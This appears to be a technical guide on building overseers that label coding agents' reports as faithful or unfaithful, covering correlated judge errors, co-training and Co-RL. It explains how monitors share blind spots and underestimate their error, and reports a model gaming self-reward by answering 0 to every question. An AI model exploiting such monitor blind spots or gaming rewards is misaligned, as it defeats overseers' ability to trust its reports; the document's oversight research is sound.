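### Views of unequal accuracy

Kappa can be misleading when one view is much more accurate than the other. Suppose the log view is wrong on 5% of reports and the text view on 20%, and every mistake by the log view is also a mistake by the text view. The errors then overlap as much as these error rates allow, but kappa is only 0.35 and the correlation only 0.46, because the log view is right on most of the reports the text view gets wrong.

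The views agree on 85% of the reports in this example, and 94.1% of the agreed labels are correct. The log view alone is right 95% of the time, so filtering by agreement leaves fewer labels and makes them slightly less accurate. An overseer who saw only the kappa of 0.35 could have thought the pair was fairly good.

Klein and colleagues prove that kappa can't be high when two accuracies differ a lot. Kappa is always 0 if exactly one classifier is perfect, and it is undefined if both are. Another useful number is the share of the better view's errors that the other view also makes. This share is 100% in this example and 55% in the earlier table, where the views are equally accurate.

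### What two models have to differ in

Yang and colleagues filled in such tables for *Co-RL*, the method in which two language models reward each other for matching answers. Before that training, they gave each model 500 competition mathematics problems and compared twelve pairs.

| What the two models differ in | Pairs | Kappa | Exactly one right | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 4 | 0.51–0.58 | 19.0–24.6% | 3.0–5.2% |
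| Size or generation, within one family | 3 | 0.51–0.52 | 24.2–24.4% | 3.8–4.2% |
| Model family | 5 | 0.31–0.42 | 29.4–32.8% | 1.8–4.4% |

A different model from the same family was hardly better than a second run of the same model. With 500 problems, a kappa of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about ±0.08, so most of the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. The gap between those two rows and the third is larger and consistent. Yang and colleagues also kept one model fixed and varied its partner. Compared with a second run of the same model, a partner from another family lowered kappa by up to 0.18 and a partner from the same family by at most 0.07.

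These kappas understate how similar the models are. Each model answered once, with sampling settings that make its output partly random, so even a model paired with itself reached only 0.51 to 0.58. An overseer can roughly correct for this by dividing the correlation between two models by the geometric mean of the two models' correlations with themselves. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different companies, the result is about 0.8. The two models therefore tend to struggle with the same problems, and much of their apparent independence is sampling noise. Running each view several times and taking the majority label would remove most of the noise and raise the measured correlation.

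### Why yes/no labels hide more shared errors

When two models both fail on a math problem with a free-form answer, they usually give different wrong answers, which is an advantage that mathematics has over oversight. The last column of the table shows that, in the twelve pairs, the two models gave the same wrong answer on only 6% to 20% of the problems that both got wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were both wrong on 28.6% of the problems but gave the same wrong answer on only 1.8% of all problems. They were both right on 42%. An agreement filter would have kept 43.8% of the answers, and about 96% of those would have been correct. If the problems had been yes/no questions with the same pattern of right and wrong, the models would have agreed on every problem that both got wrong, so the filter would have kept 70.6% of the answers, and only 59% of those would have been correct.

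With three possible labels, judges can all be wrong about an item without choosing the same label. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. They all gave the same wrong label on only 29 of the 51 items that all nine got wrong.

An overseer could gain some of this advantage with the coding-agent reports by requiring each view that labels a report unfaithful to identify the false claim and the line of the log that contradicts it. Two false alarms would then often point to different claims, and the overseer could discard them. The method doesn't help when both views miss an unfaithful report, because a view that labels a report faithful has no false claim to identify. The blind spot in the earlier example could consist entirely of such shared misses.

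### How alike language models' errors are

If the overseer takes one view from a separate model, studies of many models give an idea of what dependence to expect.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 349 models' published answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' published answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

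| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

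Different names are poor evidence that two models are independent. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An overseer who used this pair as two independent views would in effect have only one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also finds that errors become more alike as models improve. It uses a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which changes kappa in two ways. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and the models' output probabilities replace their single best answers. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement is

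p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)·m

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). As with kappa, CAPA is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). With two options and no probabilities, it is the same as kappa on right and wrong. For yes/no labels, it therefore adds something only if the overseer also has each view's confidence.

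Goel and his co-authors sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the rise wasn't just because capable models fail mainly on hard questions.

Another explanation, that the trend is partly a product of the benchmarks, is harder to rule out. Kim and colleagues note that their measure and CAPA treat all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and better models may choose those more often. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two accurate models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Even so, an overseer shouldn't expect two stronger models to make mistakes that are more independent than those of two weaker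 ones.

### Judges that share the mistakes they judge

These similarities directly affect oversight when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own developer. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

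Goel and his co-authors tested a more realistic kind of judging, using 8,707 questions that make sense with or without multiple-choice options. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure the accuracy of 39 models and their similarity to nine judges. The judges then decided whether the models' free-form answers were correct, without seeing a solution. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

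Across all nine judges, the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, because more accurate models are also more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

When the two views of the coding-agent reports come from different models, the overseer has to consider both of those models and the agent itself. If both views resemble the agent, they may accept its mistakes for the same reason. Their errors would then coincide even if the views were not especially similar on other material.

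The weak-to-strong experiments in the same paper show how much a model can gain from a less similar partner. Before training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy. Their weaker supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, and training on true labels instead raised it to 86.3%. Goel and his co-authors estimate that a student could reach 89.2% if it also learned everything that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong.

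### How many independent votes a panel contains

Two studies from 2026 express dependence as a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would be worth as much as the actual panel. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, the formula is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Two views with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 votes. However many judges there are, the total can't exceed 1/r.

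The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Ambiguous items could account for part of the overlap, since the correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of those people agreed.

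*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check synthetic labels for e-commerce, reports similar figures for a panel of 21 judge configurations. The average correlation between them was 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel of 21 still did better than any of its members, whereas the panel of nine did no better than its best member on most tests.

The two studies' results differ on whether choosing judges from different families helps. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and changing the prompt added little compared with changing the family. In the panel of nine, the correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs within a family than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation,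 at 0.60. A separate model is therefore worth trying as a second view, but its independence needs measuring like any other view's.

When all nine judges reasoned in writing before answering, their average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. This suggests that two views shouldn't both rely on written reasoning. It doesn't rule out pairing a direct reading of the model with a reasoned verdict, because the experiment didn't measure the correlation between a judge that reasoned and one that didn't.

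### Why two views can't reveal their own accuracy

Trusted labels are expensive, so it would be useful to learn the views' accuracy from unlabelled reports alone. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, worked out when this is possible. (Two of them are the inventors of co-training.)

Unlabelled reports show how often two views agree, and the earlier formula relates that rate to their errors:

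agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2b

If the views have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share b of cases, this is one equation with three unknowns. If the overseer assumes that the errors are independent, b becomes e₁·e₂, which still leaves two unknowns.

Adding views doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. With N views, the unknowns are each view's error rate and, for each group of two or more views, the share of reports on which all of them are wrong. Platanios and colleagues show that there are always at least N more unknowns than equations.

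### How three independent views can do it

Three views are enough if their errors are independent. Define c₁₂ as twice the agreement rate between views 1 and 2, minus 1. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree half the time. Substituting e₁·e₂ for b in the agreement equation gives

c₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

and the same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels views 2 and 3, which leaves

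(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂·c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose views 1 and 2 agree on 78% of the reports, views 1 and 3 on 74%, and views 2 and 3 on 71%. The values of c are then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and the formula gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64. View 1 is therefore wrong on 10% of the reports. The same calculation gives 15% for view 2 and 20% for view 3.

Taking the square root also requires assuming that each view is right more than half the time, because three views that were wrong 90%, 85% and 80% of the time would agree exactly as often as three that were wrong 10%, 15% and 20%. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) presents a more general method with the same ambiguity. The method can estimate a model's performance only up to a relabelling of the classes, so the paper reports the result for the most favourable relabelling. A few trusted labels are enough to choose the right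 relabelling, as they are for choosing among the four labellings that fit Blum and Mitchell's data.

That method also allows for views that make more mistakes on one class than on the other, as long as the views are independent given the true label. The simple formula is slightly inaccurate for such views. If three views each miss 20% of unfaithful reports and wrongly flag 4% of truthful ones, each view's true error rate is about 9.9%, but the formula gives 9.2%.

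The idea of estimating errors without knowing the truth is much older. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how reliably different observers recorded facts about patients when nobody knew the true answers. Their algorithm starts with a guess at each true answer, such as the majority opinion, and uses these guesses to estimate every observer's error rates. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, replace this loop with a calculation from the covariances between classifiers. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the amount of unlabelled data grows, but again the proof assumes independence.

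### How a shared blind spot defeats the estimate

In the earlier example, the views share a blind spot of 5% and are each wrong 10% of the time. With a third view of the same kind, each pair agrees on about 90.5% of the reports, so every c is about 0.81. The formula gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.81, so the estimated error rate is about 5%, half the true rate. The estimate is even slightly lower than the 5.3% error rate outside the blind spot, because unanimous mistakes raise the views' agreement, and higher agreement gives a lower estimate.

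The overseer would then badly underestimate the number of wrong labels. Two independent views with error rates of 5% would give the same wrong label to about 50 of the 20,000 reports, but these two views do so for about 1,053.

If only two of the three views make correlated errors, the formula can underestimate their error rates and overestimate the third's. Suppose all three views are wrong 10% of the time. Views 1 and 2 are a probe and a verdict from the same model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. View 3 comes from another model, and its errors are independent of theirs. The formula gives error rates of 4.7% for views 1 and 2, and 14.7% for view 3. An overseer who trusted these figures might drop view 3, even though it is as accurate as the others and is the only one whose errors are independent of theirs.

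Platanios and colleagues have a method for estimating error rates when the errors are dependent. Of all the error rates that fit the observed agreement, it chooses those that make the errors as independent as possible. Its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on two real data sets. In one, a program called NELL sorted noun phrases into categories using views such as a phrase's spelling and the words around it.

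If all three views share a blind spot, however, the agreement rates give the method no basis for choosing the right answer. Independent views that are each wrong 5% of the time would fit those rates exactly, so the method would choose that solution. A fourth view with the same blind spot would hardly help. The four views would split two against two on about 283 of the 20,000 reports, compared with 269 if they were independent and each wrong 5% of the time. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.

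The same weakness appears with real judges. On one of the data sets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dawid and Skene's method combined the judges' votes less accurately than a simple majority (70.7% against 72.0%). On another it did slightly better than the majority (89.5% against 88.7%), but closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

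The three-view estimate is still useful alongside trusted labels. In the blind-spot example, unlabelled data suggests an error rate of 5%, but a view would be wrong on about 20 of the 200 reports with trusted labels. The 95% interval for its error rate would then be 6.6% to 14.9%, which excludes 5%. The overseer could conclude that the views share errors without measuring the correlation precisely. With 200 trusted labels, the overseer would detect a gap this large for a single view about four times in five. A blind spot of 1% would usually be missed, because the estimate would be about 9% and the true rate 10%. Every view would still give the same wrong label to 200 of the 20,000 reports.

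## Running the co-training loop

Once an overseer has chosen two views and checked how often they fail together, training can begin. The outline is still that of the 1998 algorithm, but later work has changed most of its settings. For the 20,000 coding-agent reports, the loop could run as follows:

1. Seed each view with a first classifier, using trusted labels or a prompted model's verdicts.
2. Have each view label a batch of reports and attach a confidence score to every label.
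3. Select the labels that seem reliable enough to pass on, class by class.
4. Give view A's selected labels to view B as training data, and view B's to view A.
5. Retrain each view on the labels it has received, mixed with trusted labels.
6. Go back to step 2 and select a larger share of the reports, until a stopping rule ends the run.

### Seeding the views

The seeds can be inaccurate, as long as their error rates on the two classes add up to less than 100%. Blum and Mitchell's theorem requires an amount of unlabelled data that depends on 1/(1 − η), where η is that sum. In *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, η started at 0.21 on the CB task, so the factor was about 1.3. On BoolQ, η was 0.93 after one round and the factor was about 14, although the starting model's accuracy of 56.4% had looked like a reasonable signal.

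An overseer should therefore check the two error rates separately. If a seed misses 40% of the unfaithful reports and wrongly flags 20% of the truthful ones, η is 0.6, and with 200 trusted labels the overseer can estimate that it lies between about 0.47 and 0.73.

A prompted judge can give verdicts without any trusted labels, but it may favour one answer whatever the report contains. The researchers who worked with GPT-3 corrected for this with a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. They gave the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and divided its later probabilities by the ones it gave for that input. Suppose a judge gives "truthful" a probability of 0.8 on a blank report and 0.7 on a real one. After the probabilities are divided and rescaled to sum to 1, the real report has a 63% probability of being untruthful.

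A probe must be trained before it can produce verdicts. Training it on the judge's verdicts would save trusted labels, but the probe would start out reproducing the judge's mistakes, so trusted labels are a better seed.

### Which labels to pass on

Keeping only the labels on which the two views agree removes much of the reason for having two views. In the earlier example, where each view is wrong on 10% of the reports and the error correlation is 0.5, the views agree on 18,200 reports and disagree on 1,800. If view A trains only on the agreed reports, it never receives a label that differs from the one it already gives. The filter discards all 900 reports on which view B could have corrected view A.

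Passing all of view B's labels to A doesn't solve the problem, because they would correct A's mistakes on 900 of the disputed reports and contradict its correct answers on the other 900. View B helps only if the overseer can pick out the disputed reports that B has right, usually by using B's confidence. If B is confident on 500 of the disputed reports and right on 400 of those, A receives 400 corrections and 100 new errors. An overseer can estimate that ratio only roughly, because a sample of 200 trusted labels would contain about 18 disputed reports.

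Some current methods deliberately pass disputed examples between models. *Syn2DRE* (2026) trains two teacher-student pairs of models to extract relations between people, places and other entities from documents. Each teacher picks the examples it is most certain about, removes those the other teacher also picked, and uses the rest to train the other teacher's student.

A reasonable compromise for the reports is to let a view block the other's label only when it confidently disagrees. View A's confident label goes to view B if B agrees or is unsure. If both are confident and contradict each other, the report goes to a person, who can give it a trusted label. This keeps the examples where exactly one view is confident, which drive expansion in Balcan and colleagues' theory.

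The overseer can score confidence in several ways. A judge that gives written verdicts can judge each report 12 times, with the majority verdict as its label and the size of the majority as its confidence. If a classifier outputs probabilities, the overseer can rank its labels by confidence and drop the least confident ones. *HDVS* (2026), which co-trains two different networks to mark objects in images, discards the labels of the 20% of pixels with the most uncertain predictions.

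The neighbour check in the GPT-3 and T0 experiments finds an example's 20 nearest neighbours in representation space and compares the number with a different label against the number expected if labels were random. If a view labels 37% of reports unfaithful, a report with that label would have about 12.6 neighbours labelled truthful by chance. If it has only two, the label counts as reliable. (The actual check also gives closer neighbours more weight.) The check worked best on representations that already placed similar texts together. In a blind spot, though, the neighbours have the same wrong label, so the check would rate those labels as highly reliable.

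*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), the closest published case to a model-based overseer, trains two reward models on human preferences to score a language model's outputs. Each model checks the training examples the other selects and filters out preferences that look mislabelled. The method also controls the order of the examples to keep the two models at a similar level, since a much weaker model would check the other's selections poorly. However, the labels come from an existing preference dataset, so the models only have to find mistaken labels, not produce new ones.

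The overseer must also decide what form the exchanged labels take. *Syn2DRE* passes on the teacher's full probabilities, so a student learns, for example, that a label is 70% likely to be correct instead of treating it as certain. Other methods, including those used in the largest recent experiments, use the label as a reward for the receiving model's own answers.

### Balancing the classes

Selecting by confidence alone can remove a class from the training data. If a judge usually assigns higher confidence to truthful reports, the most confident half of its labels may include hardly any unfaithful reports. The next classifier then flags even fewer, and the unfaithful class can disappear within a few rounds.

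Ranking the labels separately within each class prevents this. In the GPT-3 and T0 experiments, the only assumption about class balance was that each class made up at least 1% of the data. If an overseer has 200 randomly chosen trusted labels, 74 of them for unfaithful reports, the true share of unfaithful reports is probably between 31% and 44%, so a selection with only 10% would be a clear warning.

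In the same experiments, the researchers chose between versions of a model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class. A classifier that calls every report truthful has an ordinary accuracy of 63% on these reports but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The researchers measured balanced accuracy on pseudo-labels, so it helped them avoid models that had stopped predicting one of the classes, but it didn't protect against errors in the pseudo-labels themselves.

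### Keeping old labels or relabelling

Blum and Mitchell's algorithm never revises a label after adding it to the training set. This makes sense when the first labels are few but accurate, because later rounds reach harder examples and produce worse labels. Relabelling everything each round makes sense when the classifiers can correct the labels they train on.

*Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* relabelled the examples each round, because the selected labels often became more accurate. For one of the six question types in TREC, 39% of the labels that the GPT-3 view selected in one round were correct. After DeBERTa trained on them, 58% of the labels it selected for that type were correct. But for most of the other types, accuracy fell as the number of selected labels grew.

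One compromise is to change a stored label only after repeated evidence. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on deliberately corrupted labels using *DE-Venus*, their software framework for training language models with few or unreliable labels. The rule replaces a label when the model's majority answer has stayed the same for some time and makes up a growing share of its samples. It improved average accuracy at every noise level from 10% to 90%.

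The rule was less useful when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. On mathematics, the largest gain with these labels was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for wrong labels that the model was unlikely to produce by itself. When 90% of the labels were the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell sharply with or without the rule. These errors are the main concern for an overseer because a view's pseudo-labels contain that view's own mistakes.

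The framework also writes label changes into a new version of the dataset and lists them, so someone can trace where a label came from. This practice is worth copying in any run that people will have to audit.

### Mixing in trusted labels

Trusted labels would have little influence if the overseer mixed them with the pseudo-labels at equal weight. In the first round, 200 trusted labels among 10,000 pseudo-labels would make up about 2% of the training data. To raise their influence to 20%, each would have to count 12.5 times. The overseer should keep some trusted labels out of training to measure the result.

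Adding pseudo-labels can make a model worse than training it on the trusted labels alone. One *DE-Venus* test trained a model to predict which credit limit a loan applicant should receive, using 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. The company behind the data withheld the real scores, so the results are scaled to give a model trained only on the labelled cases a score of 100. Adding unfiltered majority-vote labels lowered the score to 97.

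Two methods that filter pseudo-labels raised the figure. TraPO tracks how often the model gives its majority answer as training proceeds, and keeps the unlabelled cases where this frequency changes much as it does for labelled cases. It reached 111. GeoMin checks each pseudo-label against the model's activations, and reached 114. This test is closer to oversight than most because labels are scarce and the boundaries between neighbouring credit limits are ambiguous.

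Which questions people label also matters. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ways of choosing which pseudo-labels to replace with true ones. The best strategy greatly reduced the collapse that often ends label-free training, and for most models it came close to matching training on true labels throughout. But every strategy chose only among questions whose pseudo-labels were wrong, and an overseer can't identify those in advance. In practice, an overseer can instead choose questions on which the two views confidently contradict each other, but this misses any error the views share.

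### How a model collapses when it rewards itself

The need for a second source of labels is clearest in long training runs with a single model. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a language model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. TTRL is therefore self-training with a reward in place of a label. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual pattern in such training as early improvement followed by collapse.

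If seven of a model's 12 answers to a question are the same wrong answer and the other five are right, training by majority vote rewards the seven. The wrong answer might get nine votes the next time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case. A small Qwen model was trained on problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, and almost none of its majority answers were right. During training, the share of its samples that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero.

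A model can also ignore the question. In one example from *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025), a model trained on its own majority votes correctly worked out that the answer was 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. A model that answers 0 to every question always earns the full reward, because its samples always agree. Models rewarded for certainty instead repeated the same text until they reached the length limit.

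Collapse would be even easier with yes/no labels. A judge that labels every report truthful is perfectly consistent, and two such judges always agree with each other. Labelling every report truthful is one of the four labellings that Blum and Mitchell's unlabelled data can't rule out, so class balance and trusted labels remain necessary even with two views.

Label-free training doesn't always collapse, and researchers still disagree about when it works. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found problems in long runs for every model except one specialised in mathematics, which stayed stable when trained on mathematics with majority-vote rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains why such rewards can work even when many votes are wrong. Errors in the rewards can largely cancel out across a batch of questions, except for any component they share.

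### Co-rewarding: a rephrased question or a slower teacher

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent collapse without adding a second model. Their first version has the model answer each question in two forms, the original and a larger model's paraphrase, which has the same answer. The majority answer to each form determines the rewards for the other. This is close to co-training on two views of one model, except that both views train the same weights.

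In the second version, the labels come from a teacher whose weights slowly follow the student's. Each step moves them 1% of the way towards the student's weights early in training, and only 0.01% by the end. At the early rate, the teacher takes about 69 steps to make up half of a change in the student's weights. If the student suddenly shifted towards answering 0, it would earn no reward for this at first, because the teacher would still give the old answers. The third version combines the paraphrases with the slow teacher.

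The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training on either of two collections of mathematics questions.

| Model and training questions | Own majority vote | Paraphrase | Slow teacher | Both | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 79.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 77.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 46.8% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 51.6% | 47.0% |
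| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO-14k | 73.4% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k | 42.8% | 46.0% | 49.8% | 48.6% | 49.4% |

Paraphrasing was enough to keep training stable on the MATH questions, but training still collapsed on DAPO-14k, where the two Qwen models scored within half a point of what they did when trained on their own majority vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH questions can be paraphrased in more varied ways. Training with the slow teacher stayed stable on both collections, but training on true labels still scored about six points higher for the Qwen models on DAPO-14k.

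Part of the benefit of paraphrasing came from having more questions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen3-8B scored 89.8% after training on the original questions with its own majority votes as labels. Training on both the originals and the paraphrases, with each version labeled by the majority vote on that version, raised the score to 93.5%. Exchanging labels between the two versions raised it only to 93.7%. On MATH500, the exchange added 1 point for Qwen3-8B and 2.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B.

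The experiments also compared a slowly updated teacher with a frozen one. A frozen teacher can't collapse along with the student, but its labels can't improve either. With Qwen3-8B on DAPO-14k, the frozen teacher's labels stayed at about the same accuracy, while the slow teacher's improved steadily. The student's final accuracy on GSM8K was 88.4% with the frozen teacher and 94.0% with the slow one. An overseer could begin with frozen teachers and allow slow updates once tests against trusted labels show that the students are more accurate than their teachers.

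### Co-RL: two models that reward each other

In *Co-RL*, Yang and colleagues trained two language models, which share no weights, on each other's majority answers. Both models answer the same question 12 times. Each model's most common answer becomes the other's pseudo-label, and the other model earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches it. Both sets of labels are fixed before either model updates, and the next batch gets new ones.

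Two pairs of models, Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, were trained on mathematics problems without using the answers. In the full version, Co-RL+, one model in each pair was given paraphrased questions. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks: three in mathematics, three in programming and one in science.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
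|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.1% | 38.7% | 50.4% | 44.7% |
| TTRL | 47.3% | 43.1% | 54.9% | 46.1% |
| Best self-rewarding method | 47.3% | 43.1% | 56.7% | 46.6% |
| True labels | 47.4% | 43.0% | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Co-RL+ | 49.3% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 47.7% |

Co-RL+ had the highest average for all four models, but that doesn't show its labels were better than true ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, true labels gave higher accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks, which are closest to what the model trained on. Co-RL+ led only because of the science benchmark, where it scored 31.3% and the model trained on true labels scored 24.2%, about the score from guessing on four-option questions. Without that benchmark, true labels would be ahead by about 0.7 points.

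Co-RL's advantage over self-rewarding was much larger late in training. TTRL's accuracy collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B, and on MATH-500 both models ended about 22 points behind the same models trained with Co-RL. The gap on MATH-500 was only two to five points in the benchmark results, so the TTRL scores there probably come from before the worst of the decline. Someone without labels might not know when to stop training to get those scores.

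Co-RL trains two models, so some of its gains could come from the extra computation. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained both models of each pair separately with TTRL and gave every method eight votes per test question. Each Co-RL model still outperformed the same model trained with TTRL. When the two models of a pair voted together, Co-RL led by 2.0 to 3.1 points across the language and vision-language pairs.

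The results for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were more mixed. Co-RL did better than TTRL in six of eight settings. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one dataset, where TTRL lowered average accuracy from 51.9% to 48.0% and Co-RL raised it to 54.4%.

Co-training with a weaker partner can still improve a model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 50.4% to 57.4% when it trained together with Qwen2.5-3B. It reached 55.8% when the smaller model taught it but did not learn in return, which suggests that letting both models learn improves the labels they exchange. Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2% when its partner was Llama-3.1-8B, which also started out weaker.

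Yang and colleagues also tried three models in a ring, each learning from the majority votes of the one before it. All five models they tested this way improved on their starting accuracy, and four did better than with TTRL.

### Lower agreement, larger gains

The versions of Co-RL differ in how alike the two models are. At the end of training, two separately trained copies of the same model agreed on 79.8% of the problems on average. Models from different families agreed on 68.4%, and adding paraphrased questions lowered this to 60.4%. Average accuracy rose across the three versions in that order. Across 12 runs (three versions for each of four models), lower agreement correlated with larger gains over TTRL, at 0.88.

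That correlation comes from few data points. It compares versions within each model, and by the usual formula its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. The versions also differed in ways other than their agreement rate, because a partner from another family brings different knowledge and a paraphrase brings new training text.

Low agreement isn't a goal in itself. Two models guessing at random would agree very little, and when two models disagree about a problem with one right answer, at least one is wrong. The result supports choosing views whose errors overlap less, as the overlap measurements before training also suggest, but it doesn't show that an overseer should keep two views from agreeing. In the vision-language runs, the exchanged labels became more accurate while the models continued to disagree on many problems, which is a better sign than either trend alone.

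### Why two models can correct each other, and when they can't

*Co-RL* includes a theorem that explains both the collapse and the correction. It considers a single question with one right answer and one wrong answer. Let p be the probability that a model gives the right answer. When the model rewards itself, it converges on whichever answer it was initially more likely to give, so p rises to 1 if it starts above one half and falls to 0 if it starts below.

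With two models, A and B, the rates of change are

change in p_A = q(p_A) × (2V(p_B) − 1)

change in p_B = q(p_B) × (2V(p_A) − 1)

Here V(p) is the probability that a majority vote is right, and q is always positive. Model A's own probability therefore affects only how fast A changes. A improves if B is usually right and gets worse if B is usually wrong.

When one model favours the right answer and the other the wrong one, each moves the other towards its own answer, so the probabilities they give the right answer both move towards one half. The equations treat right and wrong answers symmetrically, so the model that starts closer to one half crosses it first. Both models then favour the same answer, and the probability they give it approaches 1. That answer is the right one if their starting probabilities for the right answer add up to more than 1.

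| Starting probabilities of being right | Sum | Each model alone | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.1 | One right, one wrong | Both right |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | Both wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.9 | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |

In the first case, the correct model starts 0.4 above one half and the incorrect one only 0.3 below it, so the incorrect one changes its answer first. In the second, both models make the same error, so having a second model doesn't help. In the third, the model at 0.6 would have reached the right answer alone, but its partner is further from one half and pulls it to the wrong answer.

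Yang and colleagues emphasise that co-training enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right. It also enlarges, by the same amount, the set from which both end up wrong. They illustrate the benefit with two models that start at 0.9 and 0.2 on half the questions, and at 0.2 and 0.9 on the other half. Alone, each model would end up right on 50% of the questions, and together they would be right on all of them. With starting values of 0.6 and 0.3 instead, each would still reach 50% alone, but together they would be wrong on every question.

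Whether the exchange helps therefore depends on which model is surer when they disagree. An overseer can estimate this before training by having each view judge every trusted report 12 times. For each report on which the views' majority verdicts differ, the overseer adds the two views' shares of correct verdicts. If most of these sums are above 1, the theorem predicts a gain. The check is rough because only about 18 in 200 reports produce such a disagreement, but it could reveal a pair in which the mistaken view is usually more confident.

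The theorem assumes equal learning rates and very small training steps, and it omits the limits that practical training places on each update. It also treats every question separately, while real training on one report changes a model's answers to others. It predicts that the models will end up agreeing completely, but in the experiments final agreement was between 60% and 80%. The theorem also combines all wrong answers into one. This simplification matters less for oversight than for mathematics, because there is only one wrong answer when a report is either truthful or unfaithful.

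### Two views in place of two models

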